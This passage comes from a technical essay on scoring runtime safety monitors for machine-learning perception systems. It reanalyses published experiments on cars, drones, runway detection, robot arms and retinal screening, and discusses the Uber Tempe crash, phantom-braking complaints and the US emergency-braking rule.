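Adding the first two cancels S(with monitor) and leaves

Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = average of [S(perfect model) − S(model alone)]

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored model. It doesn't depend on the monitor, so any two monitors for the same model must have the same sum on the same inputs. Readers can use this to check published results quickly. Dividing the Safety Gain by the sum gives the share of the hazard that the monitor removes, which is negative if the monitor makes the system more dangerous.

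In the simplest version, S is 0 for a missed error and 1 for everything else, while M is 0 for a needless flag and 1 for everything else. If the model is wrong on a share e of the inputs, the measures reduce to familiar rates:

Safety Gain / e = recall, the share of the model's errors that the detector flags

Residual Hazard / e = the share of the model's errors that the detector accepts

Availability Cost / (1 − e) = the false-positive rate, the share of correct outputs that the detector flags

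This version doesn't account for what the override does. In the 10,000-encounter example, the model makes 203 errors, and the detector flags about 160 of them along with 296 correct outputs. That gives a Safety Gain of 0.016 and an Availability Cost of 0.030. Both scores are the same whether a flag cancels a detection (a veto) or triggers the brakes (an alarm), even though the veto nearly doubles the misses and the alarm more than doubles the false alarms.

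S has to include the harm that follows each flag to distinguish the veto from the alarm. If a miss is as bad as three false alarms, the veto's Safety Gain per encounter is 0.014 and the alarm's is −0.029, in units of the harm from one false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 300 false alarms, the veto's is −0.127 and the alarm's is 0.031.

### Scoring images or accidents

Guérin and colleagues scored the same monitors in different ways. In their first experiment, a small network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, some with altered lighting. They compared two monitors that checked whether an image's features lay in the normal range for the training images. One took its features from the classifier and the other from an autoencoder.

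When the monitors were scored on the network's errors, the autoencoder version had a Safety Gain of 0.184 and an Availability Cost of 0.304, compared with 0.074 and 0.154 for the classifier version. The classifier version's Availability Cost was lower only because it flagged less. It flagged 23% of the network's errors and 23% of its correct answers, so it did no better than random flagging. The autoencoder version flagged 57% of the errors and 45% of the correct answers. When the test instead treated altered lighting as the danger, the autoencoder version again had a much higher Safety Gain, but those scores don't depend on whether the network was right.

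The second experiment tests a monitor that can stop a simulated car. The car drives along a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if YOLOv5's bounding boxes change implausibly between frames. Guérin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

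| What the test scores | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of YOLO's errors and flagged about 9% of the frames that YOLO got right. But it prevented only about 4 of 8 accidents and reduced availability by 80%.

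Availability fell so far because the first flag ends the run. A needless flag in one of the 220 frames hardly changes the frame-level score, but if it comes at frame 44, the car loses the remaining 176 frames, or 80% of the run. Many frame errors don't cause accidents. If YOLO misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects them in the next, catching the first error may not prevent an accident.

The simulated car stops instantly, which favours the monitor, yet the monitor prevented only half of the accidents. With so few accidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The loss of availability was measured in runs with injected faults, so it would probably be smaller on a clear day.

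### When rejecting a safe option causes harm

In the third experiment, a drone has lost track of its position over a city and must land. A network labels every pixel of an image taken from about 50 metres up, and the software ranks landing sites that appear to contain no road, building or car. The monitor examines the best site again at full resolution. If it finds a forbidden pixel, it rejects the site and the drone tries the next one. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, possibly above a road.

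The test used 70 images, each in its original form and with five kinds of corruption. When Guérin and colleagues scored each decision to accept or reject a site, the Safety Gain was 0.805 and the Residual Hazard was 0.195. When they scored the site where the drone would actually land, the Safety Gain fell to 0.108 and the Residual Hazard rose to 0.212.

The fall from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference because the two pairs have different sums. The first pair adds up to 1.000, which as a total hazard would mean that every site was unsafe. The 0.805 is evidently recall instead, since it matches the monitor's average recall in the original drone study, Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*. The second pair adds up to 0.320, so the 0.108 that the monitor removed is 34% of the hazard. The fair comparison is between rejecting 80%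 of unsafe sites and removing 34% of the hazard, and that gap is still large.

The gap arises because rejecting a good site can send the drone to a worse one. The original study gives figures for each kind of corruption, and here are three of them:

| Images | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
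| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |

The monitor had its highest recall on blurred images, but it improved the drone's landings least there because it also rejected half of the good sites.

Guérin and colleagues also tried a more cautious version, which rejected a site if the network was unsure whether the site's pixels were dangerous. On images with shifted pixels, this version rejected 80.8% of unsafe sites instead of 69.5%, but the Safety Gain fell from 0.134 to 0.053. The gain fell in every condition except altered brightness. Needless emergency braking on a motorway can do harm in the same way.

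### Three monitors in series

Dario and colleagues used the simplest version of the measures for their runway monitors. The monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) and the OOD monitor run first, because neither needs the network's output. The network processes only the images they accept, and the box monitor then checks its output.

The ordinary test set has 2,212 images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so the starting hazard was 0.202. An image counts as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a box that overlaps the true one by less than 0.7, which is a strict limit. The last two columns divide the published measures by the shares of wrong and correct images:

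| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Errors flagged | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| OOD and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

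Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 41% of the errors, seven percentage points less than the monitors caught.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But three monitors that flagged images at random, at these rates and independently of each other, would together catch 51% of the errors. So the combined gain is weak evidence that each monitor finds a different kind of error.

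The Availability Cost is a somewhat unfair measure of the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject approaches for which the system was never specified. Those rejections may be correct even if the network finds the runway.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. Across these 15 conditions, the unmonitored hazard rose to between 0.242 and 0.816. The OOD monitor often brought the Residual Hazard down to zero, but in five conditions it did so by flagging every image, so permanently disabling the system would have given the same Residual Hazard.

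Medium-strength frosted blur had the opposite effect, making the OOD monitor worse than random flagging. It flagged 16% of the errors and 22% of the correct images. The box monitor did worst in the strongest noise, where it flagged 6% of the errors and 46% of the correct images, probably because the network often output no box for it to score.

If one image in a thousand were corrupted in operation, rejecting all of them would add at most 0.001 to the Availability Cost. The OOD monitor's Availability Cost on ordinary images is 0.150, so most of the lost availability would come from ordinary images.

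### Comparing a monitor with no monitor

The fuzzy monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns readable rules about when a camera model is likely to miss objects. The rules use the weather, the type of road, the time of day and image properties such as brightness and contrast. One rule excludes very dark images of city streets on clear nights.

When the test counted only hazardous misses of a stopped car, the monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.0 and an Availability Cost of 0.032. It flagged none of the about 11 such misses in roughly 2,300 images, and it needlessly flagged about 3% of the images. In this test, the system would have been just as safe and more available without the monitor. The study reasonably attributes the low gain to the model's reliability in the chosen conditions, which left little hazard to remove, but that reliability is also a reason to leave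 the monitor out.

The study nevertheless concludes that the monitor can improve safety, partly because its Residual Hazard is similar to that of the alternatives. But the sum of Safety Gain and Residual Hazard ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057 across monitors, when it must be the same for every monitor tested with one model on one set of images. Either the monitors were tested on different images or some of the calculations are wrong, so small differences in Residual Hazard can't show which monitor is better.

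The comparison also included a random monitor, an idea from Ferreira, Guiochet and Arlat (2021), *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They tested three monitors on 79 sets of images and found them no more accurate than random flagging. For a fair comparison, the random monitor should flag the same share of inputs as the real one. But in the fuzzy-monitor study, when the test counted every missed object, the random monitor flagged about 44% of the images and the fuzzy monitor flagged 3%.

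Beating random flagging isn't enough to justify a monitor, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found in *RESCUE*. They studied alarms that stop a simulated robot arm and make it restart its task. Measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 comparisons of task-completion cost showed a monitor to be better than never intervening. A monitor deliberately inverted to treat signs of progress as signs of failure still beat random alarms in all four of its tests.

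In one setting, 14% of the robot's attempts failed, and a reset used as many resources as ten typical successful attempts. Stopping a doomed attempt at once saved the equivalent of at most 0.23 resets, while stopping a good one wasted about 1.3, including the new attempt. Even a perfect failure detector would therefore waste more than it saved if it stopped more than about 3% of good attempts. For the real monitor, the limit was about 1%. Its designers had aimed for 5%, and it stopped 7% in the final test.

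When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues kept the same alarms but changed the fallback from a reset to a short recovery movement, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although it still wasn't clearly below zero. One monitor reduced costs even with resets, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed. A monitor's value therefore has to be recalculated for each new fallback or failure rate.

### Running each scenario twice

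Ferreira and colleagues describe system-level tests that play the same scenarios with and without a monitor. A team can organise such a test as follows:

1. Freeze the primary model, the detector, the threshold and the fallback.
2. Choose scenarios and estimate how often each kind occurs in operation.
3. Run each scenario with the monitor switched off and record the outcome.
4. Restore the same starting state and run it again with the monitor on.
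5. Count the misses and false alarms that the monitor removed and those it added.
6. Repeat the test with random flags at the same rate, then report the results for each type of hazard.

The second run is necessary because an intervention changes what happens next. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad therefore advise assessors to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). On a public road, this requires a model of how other people would have behaved, so the answer is less certain than in a simulator.

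*Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions that only a new kind of alarm had caught in time, applying full braking from the moment of the alarm. The system avoided 82 of them. A team would still have to run hazard-free scenarios to measure how often the alarm causes needless braking.

The replay must also match the original run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored 3,000 saved states, and the robot's joints moved exactly as before in every replay. But a stricter check showed that some replays had given the robot different sensor noise from the original run. They corrected the error and repeated the affected tests.

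The scenarios should include both hazards and harmless objects, and both familiar and unfamiliar ones:

| Scenario | Example | What to check with a veto | What to check with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hazard | An adult crossing the road | Whether it cancels correct detections | Whether it catches the model's misses |
| Unfamiliar hazard | A person in a bulky costume | Whether it cancels a detection because the person looks strange | Whether it brakes when the model reports nothing |
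| Ordinary harmless scene | An empty road | Whether it removes false detections of shadows or posts | Whether it brakes for nothing |
| Harmless oddity | A plastic bag or an unusual road marking | Whether it removes false detections | Whether it brakes because the scene looks strange |

A test needs both harmless and hazardous unfamiliar objects to show whether the override suits the system. Every flag on these objects makes a veto look good if they are all harmless, or an alarm look good if they are all hazards.

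An unfamiliar hazard can also expose faults outside the detector. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter in which animals crossed the road in front of a car. A monitor based on the planner's uncertainty raised no flag. A second monitor, which checks safe distances, produced a braking plan, but the software scored the original plan higher and followed it. The car braked too late to avoid a collision. A test of the second monitor alone would have counted its response as a success.

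Results can differ greatly between types of hazard. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that with one braking monitor, collision rates were 0.6% for stationary objects, 14.8% for road users coming from the side and 55.6% for oncoming ones. The simple average, 24%, doesn't show these differences. A different monitor had a lower collision rate with oncoming road users, 43.6%, so the best choice depends on which hazards the car will meet.

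To turn results by type into an overall failure rate, the team has to weight them by how often each type occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario as

∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) describes how common the scenario is in operation. Suppose a system fails in 5 of 100 dusk scenarios and in none of 100 daylight ones. If 5% of real encounters happen at dusk, the estimated failure rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, although the system failed in 2.5% of the tests.

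### How little a clean test proves

A system that passes every test may still fail fairly often. If its failure probability is p, the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
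|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row uses the number of pedestrian encounters in SMIRK's whole-system test, although the formula doesn't strictly apply there because the designers chose those encounters. For false alarms, each trial can be an hour of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car makes fewer than one needless stop per 1,000 hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of driving with no needless stops.

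Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a car passes 300 trials and 30 of them involve children, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% for the whole set but about 10% for the trials with children. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. A braking test that records only collisions, for example, would pass a car that stopped a few centimetres from a pedestrian.

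A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. If the team retrains the model to fix the fault, it can't keep the earlier passes and drop the failure from the count, because the new version may fail in scenarios that the old one passed.

The trials also have to be independent. Running one scene with 50 strengths of rain gives much less information than running 50 different scenes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had hundreds of variants of only ten basic tasks. When they allowed for this overlap, the 95% interval for one monitor's extra resets per task widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

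Few teams can stage thousands of independent encounters, so they may turn to records from operation. Salako and Muhammad warn that these records must distinguish misses from false alarms. They give an example log of 50,000 decisions with two failures of each kind. The 95% limit on misses is then about 1 in 7,900 decisions. If the log recorded only four failures of unknown kind, a cautious assessor might assume that all four were misses, which gives a limit of about 1 in 5,500. Salako and Muhammad show that in their Bayesian assessments, attempts to use such incomplete data conservatively can still make a system look safer than it is.

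## What systems in service show

Makers of cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices do not appear to publish how often an OOD detector overrides a model in service, or how often the override is wrong. The closest public records cover other filters with the same trade-off, such as a delay before a car brakes hard or a check that rejects blurred medical images. They also describe cars braking when there is no hazard, which is the error an override is meant to prevent.

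### A one-second delay before braking

After dark on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running Uber's experimental driving software and hit her at 63 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

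The filter in this case was a time delay, not an OOD detector. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed the braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

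Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. It had some grounds for worrying about traffic behind. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. (That count doesn't show how many followed needless braking.)

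The car's sensors detected the woman long before the delay began:

| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object ("other"), standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately a vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane, with room to steer around it |
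| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's lane, with no room to steer around it: the delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

The delay alone does little to explain the death. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if the braking it permitted couldn't fully prevent a collision, which was already the case 1.2 seconds before impact. Without the delay, the software would have alerted the operator and begun slowing the car gently at that point. The earlier alert would have gained almost nothing, because the operator looked up about a second before impact anyway.

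Dropping both rules would have helped more, but the other braking limits would still have kept the car from stopping in time. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 70 km/h when the delay began. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 0.85 g. With Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, and would have hit the woman at roughly 50 to 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that change and no delay, the calculated impact speed is about 37 km/h.

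These estimates assume that she would still have been in the car's path, but hard braking might have given her time to leave it. Uber's software switched off the Volvo's own emergency-braking system while driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that this system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, the standard car also avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

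The Volvo system would have worked as an alarm that could brake when Uber's software did not. Uber disabled it because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between two conflicting commands. Uber's engineers solved both problems after the crash.

### How the software treated an unknown object

The loss of the first four seconds matters more than the delay, and part of that loss resembles a badly chosen fallback for unfamiliar input. The software labeled an object "other" when it couldn't place it in a known class. It assigned such an object no goal, predicted that it would stay where it was, and didn't count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. A woman halfway across the road but not yet in the car's path therefore didn't count as an obstacle while she was labeled "other".

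Each change of class made this worse, because the software then discarded the object's earlier positions, even when the new class was a known one. Without that history, it couldn't work out that the object was moving sideways towards the car's lane. It would have done better with a simpler rule that anything that has moved steadily across a road for three seconds will probably keep moving, whatever its class.

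Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, the revised version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

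### The operator as fallback

Uber relied on the operator to brake when the software did not, much as SMIRK's designers relied on the driver. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors.

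The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone, and spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards it. The earlier example treated one miss as being as bad as 20 false alarms, assuming that the driver fails to brake after one miss in fifty. If an operator who looks down 34% of the time fails to brake whenever they are looking down, the same calculation makes one miss as bad as 340 false alarms. A designer who had assumed an attentive driver would have chosen the veto where the alarm was better.

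This operator's behaviour was extreme, but the NTSB cites research showing that people are generally poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer. The driver can therefore become a less effective fallback as the primary model improves.

Uber removed the delay in stages and reported no increase in needless hard braking. That suggests the delay had prevented few false alarms, but the evidence is weak because by then the cars were driving at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop. The old limit was 72 km/h on ordinary city streets.

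### Braking for nothing

Drivers complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about "phantom braking", which is braking caused by a false alarm. In the cases below, emergency braking or cruise control slowed the car when there was no obstacle. None is a known failure of an OOD detector, but they show what happens when nothing stops a false detection.

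Claims Journal (2019) reported on the Nissan investigation, Carscoops reported on the Volkswagen investigation, and Insurance Journal (2024) reported the opening of the Honda investigation. NHTSA summarizes the problems with Daimler's trucks in *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) and with Tesla's cars in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

| Vehicles | Complaints or reports | Crashes | Injuries |
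|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue | Over 840 | 14 | 5 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, at opening | 46 | 3 (including any fires) | 2 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 model | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 models | 347 | 24 | 13 reports with an injury |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 models | About 25,900 | 0 | 0 |

One of the Daimler reports also involved a death. NHTSA collected these allegations but has not traced the reported crashes to the braking system.

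The share of false-activation reports that involve a crash varies too much between manufacturers to give a general crash risk for a false alarm. About one in 14 Daimler reports involves a crash, compared with none of the almost 26,000 in Tesla's record. The size of the slowdown doesn't explain the difference. Daimler said that most of its false activations were very brief and cut the truck's speed by only 8 km/h, whereas Tesla drivers typically described losing 16 to 32 km/h within three seconds. The Tesla drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, which may have helped prevent crashes. Reporting habits probably matter too, because a driver who briefly loses 8 km/h may not report it unless something hits the truck.

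Complaint counts also depend on publicity. NHTSA observed that Tesla complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring action, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. The case concerned cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance features, not emergency braking.

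Some of Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with its change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and many drivers described sunny roads with shadows. This fits the earlier point that a second sensor can reduce false alarms without adding misses, but it doesn't prove that removing the radar was the cause. In the Daimler case, three versions of one braking system produced reports at similar rates, while a different supplier's system had a significantly lower rate on the same truck models, so the difference probably came from the braking system.

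Manufacturers and dealers can also disagree about what counts as an error, and a dealer who calls a false alarm normal is discarding a record of it. Accardi reports in *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes* that Honda acknowledged 412 reports, and that some dealers had told owners the braking was normal.

### The US emergency-braking rule

In May 2024, NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In tests, they must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 80 km/h with no braking by the driver, and at up to 100 km/h with some. They must also avoid pedestrian dummies, including in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

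The rule tests for false alarms in only two scenes. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover a trench in the road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The automatic brakes must not add more than about 0.25 g of deceleration in either scene. The definitions in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, include the steel plate among the test objects.

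NHTSA's two false-alarm tests check two known causes of needless braking. A car could pass both and still brake for shadows, and the results don't provide an estimate of how often it brakes needlessly in ordinary driving. NHTSA considered requiring data storage instead, but kept the tests.

A dozen companies and industry groups warned that the higher test speeds would cause more false alarms. At higher speeds, a car has to start braking when an object is further away and harder to identify. NHTSA replied that a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid had already avoided every collision with stopped and slower-moving vehicles at the proposed speeds. This is good evidence that a car can meet the limit on missed hazards, but it doesn't address the companies' warning because the tests can't measure how often the Corolla brakes unnecessarily.

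NHTSA inferred from the comments it received that carmakers control false alarms mainly by "detuning" their systems at higher speeds. Detuning is another filter that, like a veto, trades off false alarms against missed hazards, and it weakens the system at the speeds where a miss does the most harm. Only about 1% of deaths in rear-end crashes happen on roads with a speed limit of 40 km/h or less.

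Ford argued that hard braking at high speed can also hurt people, citing an internal study in Germany that it said had found more rear-end collisions when emergency braking began at speed differences above 60 km/h. NHTSA couldn't evaluate the study because Ford supplied no data. NHTSA also suggested that such crashes might not happen if every vehicle had a compliant system, but replacing older cars would take many years, and the following car must have the system for this to help.

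In November 2024, NHTSA made small corrections to the rule and rejected the other requests for changes (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, says that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In it, the agency asks for data on false braking and its risks, which could help fill the gap left by the two tests.

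The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA finalizes the proposal. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to all road users, as quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The delay will lead to more deaths if carmakers would have met the original date without many more false alarms, but nobody has published the data needed to judge whether they would have.

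### Driverless cars and school buses

Recent recall filings for driverless cars don't always explain why a system failed to respond to a hazard. Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because most of the incidents it identified happened after the remedy date of 17 November 2025. The inquiry also has to establish the causes, and until it does, the incidents can't be attributed to perception, planning or anything resembling an override.

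The school bus case shows that a software fix needs to be tested in the situation that prompted it. The case was also unusually well documented, because school buses often carry cameras that record passing cars, and Austin's school district reported violations.

### Refused images in eye clinics

Medical screening has better figures on refusal, although they come from an input-quality gate, which checks whether an image is good enough to read. Google tested a system with such a gate in Thailand to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses put 1,838 images through the system in the first six months and that it refused 393 of them, or 21%.

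The designers had made the gate strict to avoid wrong readings of poor photographs. But many clinics had no properly darkened room, so the photographs were often poor. Nurses spent time retaking them, and patients whose images remained unreadable faced having to travel to a specialist elsewhere and perhaps take a day off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they thought the patient's eyes were healthy.

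The gate is closer to an alarm than a veto, because a flag leads to the cautious action, a referral. The referral protects patients only if they go. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients whose images the gate refuses have the disease, and only half of the 100 see the specialist. About 5 cases then go undiagnosed, some of which the model might have found in the blurred images. In the earlier fallback formula, r would be 0.5. The researchers later had an eye specialist review refused images before referring patients, which spared some of them the trip.

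A larger prospective study in Thailand handled refusals similarly. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, analysed 7,651 patients. The system found 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight and correctly cleared 95.4% of the other patients. It was reported that 31.5% of patients got a referral, but that figure combines referrals for disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many were due to unreadable images alone.

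A device's reported sensitivity can leave out the cases it refused. In the trial that led to US authorisation of IDx-DR, another retinal screening device, 33 of the 852 participants with a reference diagnosis (3.9%) got no result from the device. The sensitivity of 87.2% reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) covers only participants who got a result. The refusal rate is much lower than in the Thai clinics, but it counts people who still had no result after repeat photographs and, where needed, eye drops to widen the pupils, while the Thai figure counts images. An assessor should ask for the refusal rates per person and per image, and for what happened to the people without a result.

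In *Does your dermatology classifier know what it doesn't know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested a true OOD detector for medicine, which flags skin conditions too rare for the classifier to learn. They used different rare conditions for training, tuning and testing, so the detector had to flag diseases that weren't in its training data. They compared systems with a cost matrix, which assigns different penalties to a wrong diagnosis, a needless refusal and a confident answer about an unknown condition. This is the right way to compare overrides, but the study used stored images, so it doesn't show what doctors or patients would do after a refusal.

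### Aircraft that taxi by camera

The best-known aviation example is a demonstration, not a system in airline service. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) built a safety architecture around a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The architecture, which is related to simplex, uses more than an OOD detector. Several different monitors check for unsafe behaviour, and a trusted component takes over if they detect it. In the demonstration, the architecture kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

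Taxiing suits this design because a slow aircraft on the ground can usually stop. An aircraft on a landing approach, the task in the runway experiment, can't stop, so a flag has to lead to another source of guidance or a climb away from the runway. A demonstration with known defects can't show how often the aircraft would stop needlessly in daily operation. An airport would want to know that rate before allowing such an aircraft, because a needless stop can block a taxiway.

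### Who notices each error

| Case | Error that people notice | Error that can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's braking delay | The car brakes hard for nothing | The delay suppresses braking for a real hazard, and nobody is hit |
| Emergency braking in private cars | The car brakes hard for nothing | The car doesn't brake, but the driver does |
| Retinal image gate | The gate refuses a usable image | The system accepts an image and overlooks disease |

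A driver feels a false alarm and can report it at once, but the US regulator, NHTSA, hears of few cases. Tesla had 25,731 reports while NHTSA had 1,182, and Daimler had 345 while NHTSA had 32.

A wrongly vetoed hazard is much harder to notice than a false alarm. The journey continues as normal if the driver brakes, and if nobody brakes and the car hits someone, the crash may look like an ordinary case of driver inattention. Investigators found the suppressed braking in Tempe because the test car had recorded its software's decisions in detail and a death had led to a federal investigation.

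This can mislead a manufacturer about the effects of its veto. In the 10,000-encounter example, the veto removes 158 false alarms and adds 4.75 misses. If attentive drivers fail to brake after one miss in fifty, those misses cause about one extra collision per 105,000 encounters. The manufacturer would see complaints fall by 80% almost immediately but might wait a long time for any sign of the harm.

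Vetoed detections therefore need a log. Hodge and colleagues say that a system in operation must record any violation that would invalidate its safety case. For a veto, the log should include every cancelled detection, with the sensor data, the detector's score, the software version and a recording of the next several seconds to help a reviewer see whether the object was a person and whether the driver braked. The log should also group frames into encounters, so that one pedestrian rejected fifty times counts as one possible miss.

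Reviewers can check a random sample of such a log instead of reading all of it. In the example, 2.9% of cancelled detections are real hazards, so a sample of about 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Sorting the real hazards by type also helps, and would have shown that SMIRK repeatedly rejected the construction worker.

The log can't reveal hazards that the primary model never reported. In the example, 5 of 9,707 silent encounters contain one, so a reviewer would need a random sample of about 5,800 for the same 95% chance of finding at least one. It is more practical to save the moments when the driver brakes or swerves hard and the system has reported nothing, or when a second sensor detects an object in the car's path. Those samples are biased towards hazards that the driver or the second sensor detected, so a smaller random sample is still worth keeping.

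Recording operators is not enough unless someone reviews the video. Uber's test cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video. The company still identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy in about the ten months before the Tempe crash, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the video of the operator in the crash. Uber later installed a system that sends a report to a supervisor whenever an operator looks away for several seconds.

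A team can do the same for a veto by automatically sending cancelled detections to a reviewer, starting with those followed by hard braking. It can also run a proposed threshold in shadow mode and compare its decisions with those of the current threshold.
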